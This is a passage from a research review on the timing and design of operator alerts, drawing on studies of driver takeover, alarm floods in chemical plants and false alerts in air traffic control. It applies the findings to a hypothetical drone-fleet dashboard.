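The experiments used different people and tasks, so the exact intervals between the rows mean little, but the overall gap is large. A typical driver resumes control several seconds before learning where the other cars are, and long before knowing how fast they are moving. If a designer sets the lead time by how fast people respond, the system will hand control to drivers who can act but do not yet understand the traffic. That may be enough when there is a stationary obstacle ahead and an empty lane beside it, but a quick swerve could cause an accident when the right response depends on a car approaching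 from behind.

### Can a request come too early?

In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2021) had 30 participants play a game on their phones while a video showed an automated car approaching a motorway exit. Between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit, the participants heard a tone and a spoken request to take over, and they pressed the space bar when they felt ready. The video then stopped, and they answered twelve SAGAT-style questions about two cars ahead, their own speed and their turn signal.

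After statistical adjustment, participants knew more with 16 to 60 seconds of lead time than with 6 to 14, and the gain levelled off between 16 and 30 seconds. The unadjusted scores give a less favourable picture of long lead times:

| Lead time | All answers correct | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 64% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 16 s | 84% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 30 s | 75% | 81% | 67% | 77% |
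| 60 s | 67% | 80% | 56% | 66% |

With a minute's notice, participants perceived more than with 6 seconds but answered fewer comprehension questions correctly. The adjusted and unadjusted results differ because Tan and Zhang adjusted for how far from the exit each participant pressed the space bar, which compares people as if they had all taken over equally close to the exit. Accuracy fell by about 0.56 percentage points for every second remaining at takeover, so the adjustment for someone who took over 40 seconds early would be about 22 points. In practice, a driver with a minute's notice can take over at once, before the situation at the exit is clear.

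The peak at 16 seconds is also uncertain, because each lead time had its own road layout and the one for 16 seconds may have been easier. Tan and Zhang excluded trials in which participants missed the exit, and only 20 of the 30 trials with an 8-second lead time remained after all exclusions. Leaving out these failures probably makes the short lead times look better than they were.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and describe the relationship between lead time and the quality of take-overs as an inverted U. Results improve once drivers have more time than they need to respond, and get worse when the lead time becomes unnecessarily long. The experiments in their overview recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose to calculate the lead time for each case:

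lead time = predicted take-over time + buffer.

The buffer protects against prediction errors and excessive time pressure on the driver. Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds, using studies that gave both a take-over time and a recommended lead time. Most of the recommended lead time is therefore buffer. Drivers who are slow to respond should have a larger buffer, since someone who needs longer to take the wheel in heavy traffic is also likely to need longer to steady the car.

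The evidence for the rising side of the inverted U is much stronger than the evidence for the falling side. Liang and colleagues cite several experiments in which very short lead times led to abrupt steering and braking or to more accidents. Their case against long lead times relies more on comfort, traffic efficiency, and a warning from Huang and Pitts (2022) that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alert and ignore it. In some studies, a longer lead time did not improve safety further, and in one experiment older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Extra time can therefore bring no benefit without causing harm, and it is still uncertain how long a lead time has to be before it becomes harmful.

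### Returning after an interruption

How early an alert must come depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) studied people overseeing a ship that a computer held in position with thrusters, in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. The 22 participants, all new to the work, monitored nine readings such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they used a set of rules to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship from its operation.

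In half of the scenarios, participants spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated attention task. Half of the scenarios included an aid that placed an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen substantially within five seconds. The arrow stayed even if the reading settled, so people who had been looking elsewhere could still see what had changed.

| Before the alarm | Aid | Correct responses | Time for a correct response |
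|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the readings | None | 80% | 14.6 s |
| Interrupted | None | 58% | 26.4 s |
| Interrupted | Arrows | 78% | 23.9 s |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy almost completely but recovered only 2.5 of the 12 seconds that participants had lost. Even this small gain is doubtful because it was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that returning operators have to recall what they were doing before they work out what has changed. The arrows helped operators work out what had changed but didn't remind them of their task.

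Interrupted participants also rated their awareness higher with the arrows, at 65% of the scale compared with 59%. These ratings may partly reflect lower effort, because the researchers used SART, which is sensitive to workload, and participants had found the work less effortful with the arrows. The accuracy of their responses is better evidence that their understanding improved. To choose correctly, they had to identify which readings were abnormal and which had crossed a limit, and an arrow alone did not show either.

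Participants who had been watching all along already knew about the changes, so the arrows that informed returning operators were only clutter to them. They chose correctly in 70% of cases with the arrows and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and they reported slightly more effort with the arrows.

The delay caused by an interruption matters more than the aid when deciding how early an alert should come. If the alarm had come 20 seconds before the last moment to act, the average participant who had been watching would have had five seconds to spare, but the average interrupted participant would have been too late, with or without the arrows. A fixed lead time can give both enough time only if the designer sets it for the person who has been away, and the person who has been watching will then get the alert earlier than necessary.

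### Giving two alerts for one event

Early alerts led to forgetting and late ones to oversights, so Gartenberg and colleagues suggest combining them. The early alert would give the operator time to notice the problem, and the later one would remind an operator who had put off dealing with it. They did not test this combination in either of their experiments.

Tan and Zhang cite a comparable proposal for cars. Holländer and Pfleging (2018) suggested showing drivers a moving visual countdown for a minute before the request to take over at a motorway exit. During the countdown, the driver could finish a message or a page and begin to look at the road, and so be partly prepared when the request came. In the take-over meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner, though this figure comes from only a few studies. A scheduled exit is also an easy case,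 because it can be predicted long in advance.

Suppose the drone operator is guiding drone 4 around a crane when drone 2 is 40 seconds from the last moment at which a landing command can save it. The first alert, a quiet highlight on drone 2, shows that a second job is waiting. If the operator has entered no command when 20 seconds remain, the second alert, a tone, sounds. An operator who needs 16 seconds for all the steps can still save the drone, even without having noticed the highlight. An operator who saw the highlight and understood the problem will need less time.

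The later alert has to be a new event, not a continuation of the first. In the aircraft experiments, the hazard kept flashing until the student resolved the danger or the aircraft took damage, yet students with early alerts still failed to return to it. The webpage experiment by Das and colleagues also supports using a sudden change rather than a highlight that is already there. A change of colour, a tone or a spoken word would be more likely to interrupt whatever the operator had turned to.

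A system could use the overload model to decide whether the later alert is necessary, but the model may be poorly suited to the errors that early alerts cause. One of its inputs is how long the operator took to look at the danger, so an operator who looks promptly and then forgets will seem attentive, at least at first. Checking whether the operator has entered a command is simpler and needs no eye tracker, but it cannot distinguish an operator who has forgotten from one who is sensibly waiting. Operators might also come to rely on the later alert and ignore the first. Finding out how serious this is would require an experiment that uses both alerts and runs long enough for such habits to form.

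### Choosing the moment

An alert must leave the operator enough time to complete the necessary steps, whatever the advantages of a later one. A driver who only has to brake may need a few seconds, but someone returning to a ship's controls after two minutes away needs close to half a minute on average, and a designer has to allow for slower people.

When more than this minimum time is available, an early alert is better if the operator has been away or distracted, if the right response depends on understanding the situation, and if nothing else competes for attention. Examples are a driver about to leave the motorway and a drone operator choosing between landing, climbing and turning back. The alert should still not come before the facts the operator needs are available, as may have happened with the 60-second requests.

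A late alert makes more sense when the operator is handling several problems at once, already knows the situation, and can respond with a quick and familiar action. Gartenberg and colleagues similarly recommend late alerts for complex work that burdens memory and early ones for simpler work in which the main risk is failing to notice. This recommendation rests on their interpretation of the errors in a single task; they did not compare a complex task with a simple one. A late alert also gives the system more time to determine whether the danger is real and whether the operator will deal with it unprompted.

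A drone operator often meets conditions from both lists. When several drones are in trouble, the operator has good reason to put an early alert aside. When dozens are in the air, the operator may know little about the one in danger and have no time to learn more after a late alert. When both conditions hold, the early alert is safer as long as something reminds the operator to return to it, because a reminder can still prompt a postponed response but can't make up for the time lost by alerting late.

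## How do alerts interact with one another and with the operator's workload?

A fleet of drones can have several emergencies within seconds, because one gust may hit more than one drone, or it can fly for hours without any. An operator may miss an alert that works well by itself if it comes among other alerts, while they are absorbed in another task, or after a long calm in which their mind has wandered.

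### Alerts seconds apart

People often miss the second of two items when it appears about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink and have studied it mostly by flashing letters or pictures on a screen to people who have no other task. Wan and Sarter (2022), in *Attention Limitations in the Detection and Identification of Alarms in Close Temporal Proximity*, studied a similar problem in a busier setting. In two experiments, participants ran a simulated parcel service while responding to visual and auditory alarms from eight drones. Wan and Sarter varied the time between the starts of successive alarms.

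The alarms masked one another, meaning that one alarm made people miss another or mistake what it was about. This happened between two visual alarms, between two sounds, and between a visual alarm and a sound, so giving one drone a highlight and another a tone does not fully solve the problem. Masking occurred at longer intervals between alarms than in the basic research, and it grew worse as the number of alarms increased, most of all when they came at the same moment.

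A designer could respond by leaving a gap between alerts, but the gap uses up the lead time of whichever alert has to wait. The operator's own work on the earlier alert uses up far more. When an operator can deal with only one drone at a time, the time budget for each alert needs another term:

waiting + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ lead time.

Suppose the operator needs 16 seconds per landing, from noticing the alert to entering the command. Drone 2 must receive its command within 40 seconds and drone 4 within 20. Both commands arrive in time if the operator starts with drone 4, but starting with drone 2 delays drone 4's command until 32 seconds, 12 seconds too late. Two simultaneous alerts that look equally urgent don't show which drone to land first, so a system that can estimate the deadlines should display the order.

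### Why one fault sets off many alarms

Chemical plants and refineries have the longest experience with alerts that arrive in large numbers. Their engineers use "alarm" to mean an alert that requires the operator to act. Each new alarm once had to be wired in and given a place on a control panel. Software removed that limit, and plants added thousands of alarms.

A single fault can trigger many alarms because the parts of a plant depend on one another. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* (Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues) gives an example from a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. A pump returns cooled liquid to the top of the tower. When the pump weakens, the top gets too warm and sets off a temperature alarm, while liquid collects in a drum and sets off a level alarm. The warmth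 then spreads down the tower and triggers four more temperature alarms, followed by an alarm for low liquid level at the bottom and finally one for high pressure. The operator receives eight alarms, none of them for the pump itself.

The column in this example is small, with only eight measurements that can trigger an alarm. At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before an explosion in July 1994, or one every 2.3 seconds. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries. According to Adhitya and colleagues, Britain's Health and Safety Executive named poor display design and poor prioritisation of alarms among the main causes.

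### How many alarms are too many?

Engineers call a burst of alarms an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes a flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

The limits come mainly from two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre, which belongs to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combined their figures into the following targets for one operator's console:

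| Measure | Target | Below target | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady operation | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 11–20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

These figures are based on the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which gives separate guidance on prompts and other signals that do not count as alarms.

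The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to handle each alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre expects the operator to use this time to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading return towards normal. Many plants exceed the target. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a survey of 37 consoles that received an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes even in normal operation.

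An operator's workload depends on the kind of alarms as well as their number. An article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering contrasts a stopped pump, which the operator only has to restart or replace with a spare, with an overfull tank, which can have many causes. An operator might handle several stopped pumps in ten minutes but only a few overfull tanks in an hour. By the article's estimate, an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if all of them are simple.

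### Testing the limits

For years the industry used these limits without testing them on people. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant companies and equipment makers, therefore paid for experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 student volunteers ran a simulated oil pipeline through ten scenarios, with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They faced each rate twice, once with the alarms listed in order of time and once with them grouped by priority.

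Response times were about the same at every rate up to 10 alarms. At 20, the students became markedly slower, though grouping the alarms by priority reduced the delay. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), a later journal article, uses this evidence to recommend a limit of one alarm per minute. That limit is cautious, because Uhack tested no rates between 10 and 20, and performance could have begun to fall anywhere in that range.

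Professional operators coped with higher alarm rates. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 pipeline and refinery workers in hour-long scenarios with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing, the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where unanswered alarms began to pile up.

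Alarms pile up when they arrive faster than the operator can handle them. At 15 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 40 seconds, and the operator is free about half of the time. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds, so an operator who takes them one by one and needs 26 seconds for each falls further behind with every alarm.

When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, the two groups performed about equally at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A test at only the lower alarm rate would therefore have shown little of the benefit of training.

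The experiments show roughly how fast people can process alarms when they have no other duties. They do not show that plants can safely double or triple the recommended rates, because a real operator also talks to colleagues, adjusts equipment and keeps records. The participants also needed only seconds for each alarm, while the guidance allows ten minutes because a plant operator has to find the cause and check that the remedy has worked.

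None of these limits applies directly to drones. Two alarms in ten minutes is an acceptable load at a refinery, but two drones that need landing commands within the same 20 seconds can overwhelm an operator, even if no other alerts arrive in those ten minutes. A ten-minute average does not show this peak. For short deadlines, a better measure is how often a new alert arrives before the operator has finished with the last one. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise advises industries without large central control rooms to adapt the figures to their own work.

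### Does ranking the alarms help?

Alarm priorities let operators answer the important alarms first when they cannot answer every alarm promptly. The guidance recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. A much larger share of high-priority alarms means that either the plant is very unsafe or the priorities are wrong.

Both groups in the Louisiana experiments used the ranking. At high alarm rates, they protected their response times to the more important alarms by giving less time to low-priority ones. A designer would want this provided that the ranking is right, but an alarm wrongly labelled as low priority would be among those given the least time.

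The evidence for grouping alarms is mixed. Grouping helped the students at 20 alarms in ten minutes, but the improvement among Buddaraju's operators was not statistically significant, even though 80% of them preferred the grouped list. One reason may be that the students faced equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, while the operators faced the recommended mixture. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, that mixture includes one or two high-priority alarms, whereas the students had about three even at ten alarms in ten minutes. An experienced operator can probably find so few urgent alarms whether or not the list is grouped.

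How operators use an alarm list may matter more than its layout. In a comparison of three designs reported in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, operators found both effective and ineffective ways to use each one. All three let operators narrow the list to one area of the plant, which reduced the number of alarms they had to read. A drone operator could similarly view only the alerts from one district or weather front.

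*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared alarms with and without priority colours in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants worked in four groups, which also differed in the kind of written or computerised instructions they used. The group with coloured alarms and paper instructions rated its instructions slightly higher than the other groups did. This is weak support for ranking alarms by priority, because the ratings reflect opinions of the instructions rather than how well people controlled the plant.

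### Removing alarms instead of ranking them

Engineers can also suppress alarms that only report the consequences of a known fault. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a test with eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. On a realistic simulator, a refrigeration compressor shut down, and the operators had to isolate their part of the plant. They also had to discover that one valve had stayed open during the isolation, although their display showed it as closed.

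The ordinary alarm system produced about 250 alarms during the shutdown, while a system that took the plant's state into account produced about five. In half of the scenarios, the operators also had a program that carried out most of the routine steps, which reduced their own actions from about 120 to eight.

The operators found the work much less demanding with five alarms instead of 250, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas, which was the researchers' measure of how well the emergency went. They counted the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so having fewer alarms apparently did little to help operators find it sooner. Only the program that took over the routine steps reduced both workload and the amount of gas burned.

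The operators knew beforehand that a valve would fail, so even those with 250 alarms had a reason to check beyond the alarm list. In a real shutdown, operators would not be warned of a second fault, so having fewer alarms might help more. The test still shows that reducing alarms leaves operators more attention for the valves but doesn't ensure that they know where to look.

Giving alarms earlier has a similar limit. Adhitya and colleagues tested a display that predicted which alarms would occur in the next several seconds. Participants chose the cause of each problem from a list of six faults. The predictions helped them answer sooner but not more accurately. The display gave them the same alarms earlier, and some faults produced identical sequences of alarms. To tell a loss of hot oil from a dirty heat exchanger, for example, participants had to look at the flow of oil.

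### When an alert interrupts other work

A single alert can be a burden if it arrives while the operator is doing something else. In a 2006 dissertation, Colcombe tested this with alarms on a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. In four experiments, the alarms interrupted people who were steering a marker on a screen or holding information in memory. Alerts with sound drew attention to the traffic quickly but disrupted the other task. Because sound draws attention this way, an operator who is guiding drone 4 past a crane cannot easily put off listening to a tone about drone 2.

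McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguished four ways to time an interruption. The drone examples in the table are illustrations.

| Method | What happens | On the drone dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The interruption comes at once and demands attention | A tone sounds and drone 2's panel covers the map |
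| Negotiated | The system signals that something is waiting, and the person decides when to turn to it | A small icon appears, and the operator opens it when ready |
| Mediated | A program estimates when the person can be interrupted and holds the message until then | The alert waits until the operator stops steering drone 4 |
| Scheduled | Interruptions come at times known in advance | A summary of all batteries appears every five minutes |

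McFarlane compared the methods by having 36 people play a computer game in which they caught figures jumping from a building, while a separate matching task occasionally interrupted them. People did well overall when they could negotiate, but they sometimes left the matching task waiting. When they were interrupted immediately, they did the matching task more promptly, but their game suffered more. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is generally the best choice unless small delays in handling the interruption matter a lot.

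Small delays matter when a drone is in danger. Negotiation also allows the delay errors that Gartenberg and colleagues observed, in which students saw an early alert, turned to something else and did not return in time. A schedule suits facts that change slowly, such as battery charge, but not a gust of wind, which can require a response before the next summary. An immediate interruption is the safest of the four when only seconds remain, but it does the most harm to the operator's current task.

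### Getting back to the task

Part of that harm comes after the interruption ends. Researchers measure it with the resumption lag, the time between finishing the interruption and resuming the original task. In that time, the person has to remember what they were doing and what they meant to do next. In *Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) found that people resumed faster if they had a few seconds' warning before the interruption, which they could use to memorize their next step.

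A monitored system keeps changing while its operator is interrupted. In the ship experiment by van der Kleij and colleagues, arrows marking the changed readings restored most of the accuracy that people lost when interrupted, but little of the speed. This suggests that a display can more easily record what the operator missed than help the operator resume the task.

An alert can cause the same loss. If an alert about drone 2 takes all of the operator's attention for half a minute, what the operator knows about the other drones is then half a minute out of date. Showing a short list of what happened in the meantime, once the operator has finished with drone 2, would address the same part of the problem as the arrows did on the ship.

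### Why the alert may not be able to wait

Since interruptions cost less at a natural pause, such as the end of a manoeuvre, it is tempting to hold every alert until one comes. The time budget sets a limit on this:

longest possible wait = lead time − time the operator needs.

Suppose a landing command can save drone 2 only if it is sent within 40 seconds, and the operator needs 16 seconds to respond to an alert. The alert can then wait 24 seconds at most. If the operator will have guided drone 4 past the crane in 10 seconds, it makes sense to hold the alert until then, which leaves 14 seconds to spare. If the manoeuvre will take 30 seconds, an alert held until it ends would come 6 seconds too late.

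The real limit is tighter because the system can only predict how long the operator will remain busy and how long the response will take, and an operator who has just finished a difficult manoeuvre may respond more slowly than average. Pauses are also rarest when the operator is busiest, which in bad weather is when urgent alerts are most likely. A system that always waited for a pause would then hold back the most alerts at the worst time. An alerting policy can weigh the harm of an interruption against the risk of delay only as well as it can estimate both.

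Sometimes the system can pause one task while the operator finishes another. If drone 4 can hover safely, the dashboard could offer to hold it in place while the operator lands drone 2. The operator would still have to work out where drone 4 was and what to do next, but nothing would have happened to it in the meantime.

### Keeping an operator attentive when nothing happens

When operators have too little to do, their attention declines during long periods of watching, and they find other ways to occupy themselves. For example, in 2009 the crew of a Northwest Airlines flight flew about 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis–St. Paul.

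In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested whether regular signals might keep such operators attentive. In an earlier experiment that gave them reason for hope, the second-best participant was distracted about 45% of the time, yet did nearly as well as the best, who was distracted only 10% of the time. The more distracted participant had switched between the task and other activities in a regular cycle. If a signal could lead other people into that cycle, they might do well without having to watch all the time.

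Nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles in two four-hour sessions. Only six targets appeared in each session, and the required work took up 2.1% of the time. The students could talk, eat, read and use their laptops. In one session, they also heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones. The chimes became more and less frequent in a repeating pattern that the researchers had set in advance, so they gave no information about the vehicles.

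The chimes brought no overall benefit. Scores were somewhat lower with them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some students found it confusing to be prompted to pay attention when they had already been doing so for some time. The students were also focused on the task 64% of the time and fully distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 34% and 44% in the earlier experiment, so there was little inattention for the chimes to correct.

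Mkrtchyan and colleagues thought that the chimes had helped one participant, the most distracted of the nine in the session with chimes. This student's attention rose and fell with the number of chimes, and the student scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. This evidence is weak. Testing nine people separately at the usual 5% level gives about a 37% chance that at least one result will be significant by chance. The student's own score was also lower with the chimes than without them, although the session with chimes came first, when the student had less practice. It is unclear whether chimes help people who are easily bored, because the experiment included so few of them.

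A chime on a timer sounds whether or not the operator is paying attention. *A BCI Based Alerting System for Attention Recovery of UAV Operators* describes a system that measures a drone operator's brain activity and tries to give a signal only when the operator is inattentive. Even a well-timed signal, though, would prompt operators to look without showing them where the problem is.

### Questions that make the operator look

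A question can direct attention to something specific. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) used the kind of question that researchers ask to measure situation awareness to keep people involved. Eight staff members and students at Delft University of Technology supervised computer-controlled air traffic in a simulator. None was a professional controller, but all knew the simulator from earlier studies.

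A question appeared beside the radar screen about every 100 seconds, and participants had 30 seconds to answer yes or no. In some runs, the questions were about perception and comprehension, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. In others, they were about comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped, and participants had to direct the aircraft themselves.

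Participants rated their workload every two minutes. Their ratings jumped when they took control, but the jump was smaller after the more demanding questions, most clearly when the automation had worked for 29 minutes. Kim and colleagues had predicted the smaller jump because they expected the more demanding questions to prepare people better for a takeover. Another possible reason is that these questions, which took longer to answer, had kept people busier before the takeover.

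Participants did not control the traffic significantly better after either kind of question. Every aircraft stayed more than the required five nautical miles from the others in all conditions, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. The experiment also did not measure whether participants understood the traffic better. Their answers could have shown this, but some of the harder questions were unclear and people guessed.

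The experiment also had no runs without questions, so it can show that one kind of question raised workload less than another, but not that either is better than asking none. Some participants found the questions annoying, especially after an early failure, when they probably wanted to watch the traffic. Kim and colleagues doubt that the tool suits professional control rooms, because it distracts people and gives them no practice in directing aircraft. They suggest using it for training, where questions could teach beginners what to watch.

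On the drone dashboard, a question such as "Which drone will reach the strong wind first?" would make the operator compare readings that no alert has mentioned. This could save the operator several seconds in understanding the situation if the wind later becomes dangerous. But the question also takes attention, and it might appear just as another drone gets into trouble. In Delft, the questions stopped when the automation failed, so they never competed with the takeover. A dashboard would need a similar rule that removes a question as soon as an alert arrives.

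## What do false and needless alerts cost?

A false alert, such as a wind warning about a drone that then holds its course, wastes some of the operator's time and can change how they treat the next alert. A needless alert is correct but gives the operator information they already have. Both add to the alert burden, which is the attention, time and trust that the operator loses because of alerts, along with the interruptions to their work.

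False and needless alerts can outnumber useful ones. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) studied how long air traffic alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. They estimated that at the centres that handle aircraft en route, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

### Why an early alert is less certain

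Early alerts are less certain because a system that looks further ahead predicts more dangers that never arrive. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) makes this point about displays that warn pilots of approaching aircraft. Collision warnings in cars tend to come late for the same reason. On the drone dashboard, a threshold low enough to warn early also triggers alerts for gusts that soon die down.

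The share of alerts that are true also depends on the base rate, meaning how common critical events are. Suppose 1 period in 100 is critical, and a detector catches 95% of the critical periods but also gives an alert in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical periods | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other periods | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
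| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, or about 16%. The detector is right in 95% of all periods, but harmless periods are so common that 5% of them outnumber the critical ones by almost five to one. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

share of true alerts = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, h is the share of critical periods with an alert, and f is the share of other periods with an alert.

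Moving the threshold changes h and f together. The table below assumes that the danger scores in critical and harmless periods follow bell curves of equal width, and again covers 10,000 periods.

| Threshold | Critical periods caught | Other periods with an alert | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 16.8% | About 1,660 | 6% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 495 | 16% |
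| High | 80% | 0.7% | About 70 | 53% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more critical periods but adds more than 1,100 false alerts. At the high threshold, just over half of the alerts are true, but the system misses 20 critical periods instead of 5.

A change in the base rate can matter just as much. If a storm makes 10 out of 100 periods critical, 68% of the alerts at the middle threshold are true. An operator should therefore take the same alert more seriously in a storm than on a calm day.

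Designers usually set alert thresholds low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible but produces many false alerts. It makes sense if a miss does far more harm than a false alert, such as when a miss could mean losing a drone and a false alert only takes a glance at a dashboard. But designers also have to consider how false alerts affect the operator's later behaviour.

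### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alerting system. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means relaxing when none does. In theory, false alerts should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. If a system never misses, operators have no reason to check the readings while it is silent, even if it gives many false alerts.

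*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid. The other groups heard a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alerts or prone to misses, and they knew which errors to expect.

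| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alerts | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid often missed failures responded to its few alerts as quickly as students with a perfect aid, so misses did not harm compliance. Students who had received many false alerts took longer to respond to a true one than students with no aid took to find the failure themselves. The students who received false alerts were probably checking the gauge first, but they still accepted about a third of those alerts.

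False alerts also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. Even before any alert sounded, users of the aid prone to false alerts tracked the target less accurately than users of the perfect aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge. They could have ignored it until the aid sounded an alert, since this aid never missed a failure.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that conspicuous errors may lower trust in the whole system. The students may instead have checked the gauge to prepare for the next alert, since the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because preparation should have made the students decide faster, and they decided more slowly. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, too few to settle the question.

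Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same imbalance with a system that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, which stood for a threat. Before each image, the system showed a red cue for a threat or a green cue for no threat. When 95% of the red cues were correct, students also trusted the green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, students ignored the green cues, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. Errors in the green cues did not reduce trust in the red ones.

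The students saw after every image whether they had been right, so false alerts were as easy to notice as misses. This weakens the explanation based on how conspicuous the errors are, although Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to errors that follow an alert. Students in every group would have done better if they had always followed the cues.

### Do operators learn to ignore alerts?

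False alerts are best known for causing the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all because earlier alerts were false. Similarly, students in the experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues looked at only a quarter of the alerts that flashed in the wrong place. But other results do not fit the simple rule that more false alerts make people perform worse.

In two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did a joystick task resembling flight control while a display warned of aircraft on course to come within three miles. The display was wrong about one aircraft in four. In the first experiment, false alerts and misses were equally common. In the second, a lower alert threshold produced four times as many false alerts as misses.

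The pilots in the second experiment were much better at telling conflicts from harmless passes. They also did better on the joystick task, probably because they spent less time checking the traffic when no alert was sounding. In some conditions, they took about a second longer to respond.

The researchers could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy, and each experiment used different pilots. About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were true, compared with 56% for the aid prone to false alerts in the study by Dixon and colleagues. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect may be stronger where critical events are rare and well under half the alerts are true.

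Evidence from working controllers also goes against a simple cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records surrounding 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses came later.

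*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the same work, reports that controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded. An alert that came afterwards was needless, and a controller could safely ignore it.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes an extreme case in West African airspace, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts in 11 months were false. In 229 cases, the system had mistaken a single aircraft's radar position and the position it broadcast for two aircraft.

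Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 thought the false alerts increased their workload and 10 thought they reduced their situation awareness. Seven usually suppressed the alerts because they came so often, although the records contain only about one a day. The controllers may have been reacting more to the proportion of false alerts than to the total number of alerts. The absence of incidents is weak reassurance because the system gave only two true alerts in the whole period.

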